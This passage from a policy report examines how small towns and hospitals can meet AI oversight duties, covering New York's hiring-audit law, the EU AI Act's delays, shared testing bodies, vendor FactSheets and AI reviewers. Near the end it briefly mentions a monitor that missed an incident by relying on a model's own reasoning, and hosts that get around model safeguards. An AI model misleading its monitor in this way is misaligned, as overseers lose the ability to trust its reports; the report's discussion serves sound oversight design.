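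Timko and Schmidt report that the department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It refused to start looking for violations that no one had complained about. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a department that has since gained a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division, under a commissioner known for aggressive enforcement. The Comptroller's findings may therefore be out of date, but even a bigger department will miss employers that stay silent unless it looks for them.

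All these results concern paperwork and enforcement, and there is very little evidence on whether hiring became fairer. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using automated tools for New York jobs because of the law. This might have spared candidates a biased tool or exposed them to human reviewers who were more biased. The published audits cannot show which happened, because they do not cover human decisions. The New York City Council has since ordered a study of how hiring tools affect employees, in *Local Law No. 25* (2026).

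### What applies in the EU in December 2026

The EU AI Act calls an organisation that uses an AI system a "deployer". Deployers of high-risk systems will have to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs and assign competent people to oversee it. Some, including public bodies, will also have to assess the system's effects on people's rights before first using it. None of these duties applies yet, because the EU postponed them in July 2026. The table draws on White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) and on *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a guide from an independent website.

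| Duty | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Avoid prohibited uses of AI | Applies. Bans on making child abuse material, or sexual images of real people without consent, began on 2 December |
| Support staff in learning about AI | Applies, in a weaker form since July |
| Be open about certain uses of AI and AI-generated content | Mostly applies since August |
| Oversee and monitor high-risk uses such as hiring and sorting emergency calls | Starts on 2 December 2027 |
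| Do the same for AI that is a safety component of regulated products, such as medical devices | Starts on 2 August 2028 |

Until December 2027, a European town with the call sorter has only one duty concerning its staff, which is to support their "AI literacy". Until July the Act required organisations to ensure that staff understood AI well enough, but now they need only take measures to help staff understand it. A town could comply by sending its dispatchers on a short course, even if they learned little.

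The EU delayed the high-risk duties because the technical standards and the bodies that certify systems were not ready. The delay was reasonable, since a hospital cannot follow a standard that nobody has written. But even a law with large fines cannot take full effect until somebody builds the capacity to test and certify systems. The delay also means there can be no evidence yet on whether these duties make the use of AI safer.

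For small firms, the maximum fine is the lower of a fixed sum and a percentage of turnover. A firm with a turnover of €2 million that broke one of the bans would face a maximum of 7 per cent, or €140,000, instead of €35 million. The July changes extended this lower limit to companies with fewer than 750 employees and a turnover of up to €150 million, which Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* calls small mid-caps. These companies can also keep simpler technical documents, but White & Case notes that many of the underlying requirements stay the same. The definitions cover businesses, so a town hall with two office workers would not normally qualify.

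A less noticed change could improve testing. Steptoe says deployers may now process sensitive personal data in limited circumstances to detect and correct bias. Missing data on race weakened many of New York's audits, and European employers that wanted to run better audits previously risked breaking privacy law.

### Federal memoranda and state policies

Two White House memoranda of April 2025 set the main rules for AI in US federal agencies. The one on use replaced a Biden-era version and requires testing and monitoring of high-impact AI. The other, on purchasing, directs agencies to write contracts that protect their data and avoid dependence on one vendor. Neither memorandum imposes duties on states or towns.

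Towns may still benefit indirectly, because a vendor that writes a test report to win a federal contract can give the same report to a town if the town knows to ask. Johnson and colleagues describe the Government AI Coalition, which local governments founded to gain a say in how AI develops. The coalition cannot fine members that ignore its advice.

The federal record so far mostly documents paperwork, and most entries for high-impact uses in the 2025 inventory were incomplete. Agencies had until April 2026 to put the practices in place, so some incomplete entries may be for systems they had not yet reviewed. A complete entry would show that an agency had described a test, but not that the test was good or that anyone acted on the result.

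States can write their own rules, but these have similar problems. New York State issued an AI policy for its agencies in January 2024. The Comptroller then examined four agencies and found that safeguards had not kept pace with the technology, Government Technology reported. According to BABL AI's *DiNapoli Audit Warns of Gaps in AI Oversight*, the agency for older people was unsure whether the policy covered its AI companion device, and the motor vehicles department exempted its facial recognition system from review. None of the four regularly audited its AI for accuracy or bias. These findings come from a public auditor, although BABL AI sells audits and so has an interest in them.

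City & State (2026) reports that New York City also relies on its agencies to declare which AI tools they use, and that some of the city's risk assessments are voluntary. By April 2026 the city had only partly carried out recommendations that the Comptroller made in 2023.

### Council approval of surveillance

Cities such as Seattle and Oakland have ordinances that require police and other departments to get the council's approval before they acquire surveillance technology. The department must publish a policy on how it will use the technology and then report on it every year. Councillors need less technical skill for this than for a bias audit, because they can reject a camera network on grounds of cost or privacy without testing it. An ordinance that covers free tools can also stop police from avoiding a vote by accepting a trial or a donation.

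There is little evidence that surveillance ordinances change what cities buy. Many local governments dropped Flock's licence plate cameras in 2025, but a council can vote down a contract even where no ordinance exists, so these decisions do not show that ordinances had an effect. A fair comparison would follow similar cities with and without an ordinance and count the tools each bought, refused and switched off.

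Departments also have to recognise what the ordinance covers. Young, Katell and Krafft, who studied Seattle's ordinance in 2019, found notable cases in which city employees did not realise that a surveillance technology relied on algorithms. Those employees could write an honest annual report that omitted the algorithms, even though these most needed checking.

The omissions in New Orleans are harder to excuse. The Washington Post reported in 2025 that police there had received alerts from a private network of facial recognition cameras for about two years. A 2022 ordinance restricted the use of facial recognition and required police to report its use to the city council, but their reports left these cases out. The council had the authority to act but lacked the information, and more reports of the same kind would not have helped.

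### The burden on small recipients

The main objection to these duties is that they are hardest on the organisations least able to comply. If a bias audit costs $10,000, an employer with 10,000 applicants pays $1 per applicant, while one with 100 applicants pays $100. The small employer also learns less from the audit, because the outcome for one applicant can change the result substantially. If 20 men and 20 women apply and the tool advances ten men and seven women, the impact ratio is 0.7. Advancing one more woman would raise it to 0.8.

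In a working text, the Council of the European Union (2026) argued that the original AI literacy duty created an extra burden, "particularly for smaller enterprises". It proposed moving the task to governments and the Commission, but the final law kept a weaker duty on organisations.

A recipient that cannot afford to comply may hide its use of AI or give it up. Local Law 144 makes hiding easy, because an employer can decide that its tool falls outside the law and nobody will normally check. A town clerk who expects to fill in a long form for every AI tool has a reason not to ask whether a software update includes AI. Giving up AI can also do harm. To avoid the paperwork, a small hospital might drop a reasonably accurate tool that warns nurses when patients are deteriorating, and the nurses would then notice some emergencies later. The evidence that employers withhold audits is stronger than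 the evidence that recipients give up AI, which is slight and comes mainly from one New York employer that stopped using its tools.

It makes more sense to scale legal duties to what a tool does than to exempt every small organisation, because a missed heart attack is as serious in a town of 8,000 as in a city. A chatbot that answers questions about rubbish collection would carry few duties, and a tool that sorts emergency calls would carry many more. Wright and colleagues similarly propose that New York's law should depend on a tool's purpose, not on how much weight an employer claims to give it.

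Somebody has to judge which category a tool belongs to, and New York State's agencies struggled to do that. A list of concrete uses therefore works better for small recipients than a general term such as "high-impact", because a clerk can recognise "software that sorts emergency calls" without knowing how it works.

### Moving duties to vendors

Another way to relieve small recipients is to require more of vendors. New York put the duty on employers partly because a city can regulate employers within its borders but not software companies elsewhere. Yet most employers lease their tools, and neither they nor their auditors usually have access to the model's inner workings or training data. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, note that the city's rules let the auditor decide how to access the algorithm and what evidence to collect. The vendor can still refuse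 an auditor's request for the training data.

Employers already share tests of the same product to some extent. Gerchick and colleagues found identical results in audits that JetBlue, Pfizer and other companies had posted for tools from the vendor HireVue, and thought the results probably came from the same underlying analyses. If one test will serve many employers anyway, it would make sense for the vendor to pay for it, publish it once and take responsibility for its quality. The inspector would also have less to check, since the 44 reports that contained the 116 audits covered tools from only 22 vendors.

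A vendor's test cannot cover everything that its customers do with the tool. Suppose that 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women score above 60 on a hiring test, but only 10 of the men and 6 of the women score above 80. If the vendor tests the tool with a cut-off of 60, the impact ratio will be 0.9 and the tool will look fair. An employer that interviews only people who score above 80 will have an impact ratio of 0.6, and the vendor may never find out.

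The law should assign each duty to whoever can carry it out. Vendors can test the general product, disclose the results by group and tell customers when the model changes. Recipients can keep a list of their tools, record the settings they choose, report mistakes and make sure somebody can switch the tool off. A town clerk could do most of the recipient's work without a statistician. If a vendor refuses to supply information the town needs, the law should penalise the vendor, because fining the town would only leave it with less money for oversight.

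Some duties will still require a local test that a small recipient cannot run. The law could let the recipient use a shared tester, and could delay the duty until one is available. For a tool as risky as a call sorter, delaying its use as well would be safer.

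## Shared testing, advice and staff

A town will find it easier to obey a law on testing its call sorter if somebody else has already done most of the testing. Suppose a thorough evaluation costs $200,000 because it uses thousands of recordings with different accents, emergencies and phone lines. No town of 8,000 people would pay that, but if 500 towns shared the cost, each would pay $400.

Even with the shared evaluation, each town needs its own test on 300 urgent calls, which costs $3,000 in paramedic time. Across 500 towns, these tests cost $1.5 million, more than seven times as much as the shared evaluation.

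Towns can also share staff. If a travelling tester works 200 days a year and spends two of them in each town, five testers can cover all 500 towns. At $120,000 each, they would cost $1,200 per town. The tester can set up the local test and explain the results, but will be away on most days when the sorter might fail.

| Task | What many recipients can share | What each still has to do |
|---|---|---|
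| Knowing which systems are in use | A catalogue of products and of updates that add AI | Ask its own staff what they use |
| Testing before use | Tests of the general product, test kits, a travelling tester | Supply local cases with known answers |
| Monitoring in use | Software that reads logs, warnings about faults found elsewhere | Find out what happened to the caller or patient |
| Correcting or stopping | Advice by phone, model plans for working without the tool | Switch the tool off and do the work by hand |
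| Answering to someone outside | Auditors and a standard form of report | Keep records and explain decisions to residents |

Most of the work in the last column depends more on local knowledge and authority than on technical skill, but it is still not easy. A 2023 California law required state agencies to report their high-risk AI systems, and they reported none, according to *A California Strategy to Leverage Artificial Intelligence to Enhance Public Service Delivery* (Brymner, 2026). A shared catalogue might have helped them recognise what they had.

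### The GovAI Coalition

San José started the GovAI Coalition in November 2023 with about 50 government agencies. By April 2026 it had more than 3,000 members in over 900 agencies, according to *San Jose moves GovAI coalition into non-profit model* (Andrews, 2026). Brymner gives over 750 state and local agencies for the same month, so the agency count is approximate.

The GovAI Coalition has grown with very little money. It relies on volunteers, and a $150,000 grant from the Packard Foundation is paying for its conversion into an independent nonprofit, San José Spotlight reports. It offers free templates for AI policies and contracts. By its own count, its members had submitted more than 100 cooperative purchasing contracts and shared over 50 examples of how governments use AI by August 2025.

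In a cooperative contract, several agencies buy on the same terms. One official told Brymner about a contract in preparation that would give every agency the same price and let others join later. A group of cities can demand error rates from a vendor that would ignore a single town. But towns that join later usually accept the contract as it stands, so the first signatories need to include the testing terms.

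The coalition's best-known tool is the AI FactSheet, a list of 23 open questions for vendors. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, analysed the 39 completed sheets that the coalition held in October 2025. Twenty-one contained no performance results, although 18 of these mentioned a measure such as accuracy. Some vendors gave a figure, such as 90 per cent accuracy in "internal testing", without describing the test. None had used a public dataset, so a buyer could not compare two products. One vendor answered the performance question by claiming a 70 to 90 per cent cut in report-writing time, which does not measure errors in the reports.

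Vendors were much better at explaining what their tools were for, and 16 of the 39 sheets got full marks for this. A clerk can therefore use a FactSheet to rule out a product meant for a different job, but can rarely use one to tell which of two suitable products is more accurate.

Kuehnert and colleagues also interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies, and their answers help to explain the gaps. Vendors expect competitors to read whatever they send a government, because public records laws may force its release. Many have also built their products on another company's model and do not know what data that model was trained on. A stricter questionnaire could overcome vendors' reluctance, but they cannot disclose what their suppliers have not told them.

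The 39 sheets come only from vendors that answered, so they don't show how often vendors refuse. Many vendors refused in the cities that Johnson and colleagues studied. The evidence that answers change decisions is anecdotal, and the clearest case is still the IT director who turned down a product because its performance information was "proprietary".

The coalition could find out more by recording every request, the vendor's reply and what the agency then bought. It could also run a trial with 200 planned purchases. Half the buyers, chosen at random, would have an expert to read the FactSheet and question the vendor, and the other half would buy as usual. If the expert helped, the buyers who had one should refuse or renegotiate more purchases and find fewer serious faults in the following year.

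Kuehnert and colleagues advise the coalition not to base a quality certificate on FactSheets alone, and suggest that governments tell each other about products they have already bought. Sharing this experience may be more valuable than a certificate, because a city that has used a tool for a year knows how often it went wrong and has less reason than the vendor to hide that.

### Government evaluations and joint tests

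Published government evaluations usually cover a model, while a small recipient buys a system built around one. Suppose a vendor offers the 25-bed hospital a summary tool that runs on GLM-5.2. The hospital's IT manager should first ask how close the tool's version of the model is to the one CAISI tested. If it is close, the manager can use the results on hijacking to decide whether the tool may read incoming email. The manager should also ask who hosts the model and what filters the host has added, because a host can get around the model's safeguards (NIST, 2026).

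The manager still would not know how often the tool leaves out an allergy. Evaluations of finished products would be more useful, and the US government may produce some. The Commerce Department's National AI Center plans to work with the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, to evaluate AI for government use (Smith, 2026, *National AI Center to Connect AI Firms With Federal Buyers*). Towns would benefit if the two bodies published their results, including those for products that failed.

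The EU co-funds testing facilities for AI in health care, manufacturing, farming and cities. These mainly serve developers testing products before they sell them. A small hospital benefits indirectly if the product improves, and benefits more if it can see the test results.

National institutes also test models together, as the British and American ones did with Kimi K3. Joint work lets them share the cost of building test environments and cover conditions that one country would miss. In 2025, members of the international network of institutes tested models in ten languages, including Swahili. A health ministry in Nairobi would learn more from the Swahili tests than from English ones, though it would still have to check the medical advice itself.

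Separate tests are also useful. When Britain's institute and CAISI each tested GLM-5.2 for hacking skill, only the British institute reported that the model was weaker in long simulated attacks. If the two had merged their tests into a single set of short tasks, neither would have noticed this weakness.

A government could measure whether any of this helps small buyers. It could send a plain-language summary of relevant test results to half of the towns about to buy a type of product, then compare what the two groups chose and what conditions they put in their contracts.

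### Testing services for hospitals

In late 2023, leaders of the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a US nonprofit whose members include hospitals and technology companies, proposed a national network of laboratories to test AI before hospitals used it. CHAI later spoke of roughly 30 laboratories. The plan collapsed in early 2025, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs*.

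At a meeting in October 2024, CHAI members were still asking who the laboratories' customers would be, who would pay, and how poorer hospitals would get the results. CHAI's head, Brian Anderson, later said that hospitals were more interested in monitoring the tools they already had than in testing new ones before buying them. One of the country's best-resourced hospitals told Anderson it was spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a handful of models.

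The US government also turned against CHAI. In October 2025 two senior health officials accused it of trying to act as a "quasi-regulatory" body and said they would not make taxpayers fund assurance laboratories. But the plan had collapsed months earlier, so the lack of a paying customer seems a better explanation for its failure.

A smaller service did open in 2025. Two medical schools, Mount Sinai in New York and Morehouse in Atlanta, supply patient data, and the company BeeKeeperAI runs developers' heart failure models on it in a secure system. Mount Sinai is also an investor in BeeKeeperAI. The developer pays for the test and decides whether to publish the result, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI collaborators open shop to validate algorithms*. When the service opened, it had no models to test. BeeKeeperAI's chief executive said another validation could "create waves" for companies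 that had already started selling.

Letting developers decide what to publish makes the service much less useful to a hospital. Suppose ten developers pay for a test, and four do badly and don't publish their results. The hospital sees six good results and can't tell the four failures from untested products. CHAI could easily fix this by announcing each test before it starts. Fewer developers might then volunteer, but a hospital could at least ask those that didn't publish what happened.

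The service also cannot test a model on a particular hospital's patients. Epic's sepsis alarm worked much better in some hospitals than in others, so a model that does well on data from New York and Atlanta could still do poorly at a hospital in rural Montana.

Fierce Healthcare reports that private companies and associations have announced various certification schemes since CHAI dropped its plan, though not all are operating. AuntMinnieEurope's *Newton's Tree debuts AI evaluation service* describes a British company's network of hospitals in Europe and the United States, which the company says will help vendors "accelerate market entry". A company that vendors pay to speed up their sales has a weak incentive to fail their products.

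Hospitals fund more of the Diagnostic AI Consortium themselves, or at least have more control over it. Twelve large US health systems, which together care for nearly 20 million patients a year, formed it to develop shared ways of evaluating diagnostic AI, according to ICT&health's *Twelve US health systems join forces to test diagnostic AI at scale* (2026). With that many patients and many kinds of scanner, they could find faults that no single hospital would see. But the members are already among the hospitals best able to test AI, so small hospitals will benefit only if the consortium publishes its methods and results.

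### Advisers, training and funds

In *Eliminating the AI digital divide by building local capacity*, Gulamali, Kim and colleagues (2025) argue that governments should help weaker hospitals build the capacity to test AI before requiring them to test it. Otherwise, they warn, these hospitals will be unable to comply and will have to go without AI. They propose a network in which "hubs", such as university hospitals and law firms, advise "spokes", such as community hospitals, on choosing a product, testing it locally and monitoring it.

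The Health AI Partnership, which Duke University's health system helps to run, is trying this. Its pilot supported four health centres and one community hospital, and the evaluation was still under way when Gulamali and colleagues wrote. The partnership has since set up a wider network and a technical assistance programme, according to Duke's institute for health innovation (DIHI, 2026).

The main precedent is an American government scheme that, from 2010, funded regional centres to help small medical practices adopt electronic records. By 2014, 89 per cent of the practices and other providers that took part had adopted at least part of an electronic records system, compared with 58 per cent of those that did not take part. Gulamali and colleagues take this as evidence that professional help was essential. The difference probably overstates the centres' effect, because providers that signed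 up for help were presumably keener on electronic records to begin with. It also measures only adoption, and many hospitals have already adopted AI but cannot check it.

The partnership could measure that ability directly. If more hospitals apply than it can help, it could choose half at random and make the others wait a year. It could then give every hospital a test copy of a summary tool with ten planted faults and count how many each one finds.

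Training is cheaper than advisers. The Pennsylvania officials preferred learning live from nearby governments to reading written guidance. Brymner's interviewees similarly said that staff respond best to training from an expert in their own agency. A town of 8,000 has no such expert, but the county or a neighbouring city might.

Peer networks can make AI projects look more successful than they are, though. Brymner points out that agencies and vendors mostly publicise the ones that worked. Long Beach, California, tried a chatbot that gave residents old or inaccurate information, and neighbouring cities could probably learn more from that than from another success. A network could ask each member to describe one tool it rejected or switched off. Organisers could also test whether the training works by giving staff a flawed AI-drafted document before the course and another six months afterwards,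 to see whether they catch more of the errors.

Universities can sometimes supply the skills for a proper test. In Los Angeles County, researchers from Georgetown and Cornell ran a randomised trial of a chatbot that helps caseworkers search the rules on public benefits. Brymner reports that caseworkers who used it gave answers that were 30 per cent more accurate. Few small agencies could have designed such a trial, but any of them can read the result and check whether the chatbot handles their local rules.

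Wellcome, the Gates Foundation and the Novo Nordisk Foundation have committed $60 million to locally led evaluations of AI in health care in poorer countries. That would pay for 300 evaluations if each cost $200,000 and all the money went on testing. The number of health ministries that changed or dropped a tool because of a result would be a better measure of the programme's success than the amount spent. A local statistician with a permanent job can also go on to test the next product, whereas a visiting team leaves a report on only one.

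Money for staff has to last longer than a typical pilot. The US government's telehealth centres of excellence helped rural clinics offer remote appointments. It gave them $600,000 in the first year and $16.25 million over five years. An AI adviser on a one-year grant would have to start looking for another job at about the time the hospital finished its first local test. Funders could report how many of the people they trained are still in their jobs two years later, alongside the sums pledged and spent.

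### Who pays and who can refuse

Shared bodies that cannot get enough public money often turn to the companies whose products they assess. Macasero reports in *San Jose reshapes AI coalition into nonprofit, eyes global role* that the GovAI Coalition plans to raise money from paid events, training and private sponsorship. Vendors can already join the coalition but cannot take part in activities that may involve procurement. The City of San José says this rule is meant to keep vendors from being disqualified from future purchases. The rule also gives buyers some protection, but it would not stop a sponsor from influencing what a training course leaves out.

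The coalition could reduce this risk by charging its members. If 900 agencies each paid $200 a year, they would raise $180,000, more than the Packard grant. The coalition could charge the smallest towns less and still employ someone with no obligations to a vendor.

Some start-ups have agreed to share revenue with CHAI instead of paying a membership fee. Hospitals can have conflicts of interest too. DIHI reports that Duke licenses its own AI platform, Scout, to other health systems, while Duke's partnership advises less well-equipped ones. Duke's advice may still be excellent, since building AI is good preparation for judging it, but a health centre should know about Scout before asking Duke which product to buy.

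Even an independent evaluator can miss a fault, and if all 500 towns rely on the same one, they all miss it. Suppose a shared evaluator misses one serious fault in five. Adding a second, equally good evaluator that uses different methods would cost each town another $400. If the two made mistakes independently, both would miss only one serious fault in 25, which is worth $400 for a call sorter. A second evaluator that bought the same recordings and ran the same software would catch almost nothing the first had missed.

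Good advice also achieves little if nobody can act on it, as with the city reviewers in Johnson and colleagues' study who could not block purchases. One official told Brymner that their unit had only "soft power" over other departments. A travelling tester would have even less, because the police chief could ignore a visitor's findings.

The council can solve this with a short rule that no department may buy a high-risk tool without performance results that a named reviewer has accepted. At least 21 of the 39 products in the FactSheet study would have failed that rule immediately. A vendor can afford to lose one town's business, but it would probably produce performance results if several hundred coalition members adopted the same rule.

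### AI as an auditor

AI could reduce the need for staff by doing some of the checking. Public audit offices already use it for their ordinary work. Digital Watch's *OECD finds audit institutions are building AI capacity but struggling to scale* reports that 87 per cent of 15 such offices had at least one AI tool in production. The offices use or test AI for tasks such as spotting odd payments and extracting data from documents, and treat it as support for auditors rather than a substitute. This shows that cautious institutions find AI useful in auditing, but not that AI can reliably audit another AI system.

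An AI reviewer could save a lot of time. Suppose the hospital wants to check 300 discharge summaries, ten of which contain a dangerous error. A nurse would need 75 hours to compare them all with patients' records. The AI reviewer might flag eight of the ten, along with 29 good summaries. The nurse could check those 37 in just over nine hours.

The remaining two errors would be among the 263 summaries that the reviewer passed. If the nurse read 30 of these as well, she or he would have only about a one in five chance of finding at least one of the errors. The hospital could easily conclude that the reviewer had caught everything.

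Planted errors are a better check. The hospital could add 20 summaries with known mistakes, such as a missing allergy or a wrong dose, and see how many the reviewer flags. If it misses eight, the nurse will know not to trust it with the rest. A shared body is well suited to this work because it could write the faulty summaries once for hundreds of hospitals, keep them secret from vendors and replace them regularly.

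Evidence from 2026 gives reason to be careful with AI reviewers. Anthropic's trial monitor missed the Mythos 5 incident because it relied on the model's own reasoning. Running the same reviewer ten times would also be a poor substitute for a second opinion, because the copies would probably share most of their mistakes, as the forecasting agents did. Using a reviewer from a different provider should help somewhat.

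These failures suggest that AI reviewers will be most reliable where they can compare an answer with a separate record. A reviewer can check the dose in a summary against the prescription without trusting the summary tool. It is much less reliable when it has to judge an agent's behaviour from the agent's own account. A small hospital could therefore start by using AI to check doses and allergies, and the nurse could spend the hours saved following up patients who came back ill.
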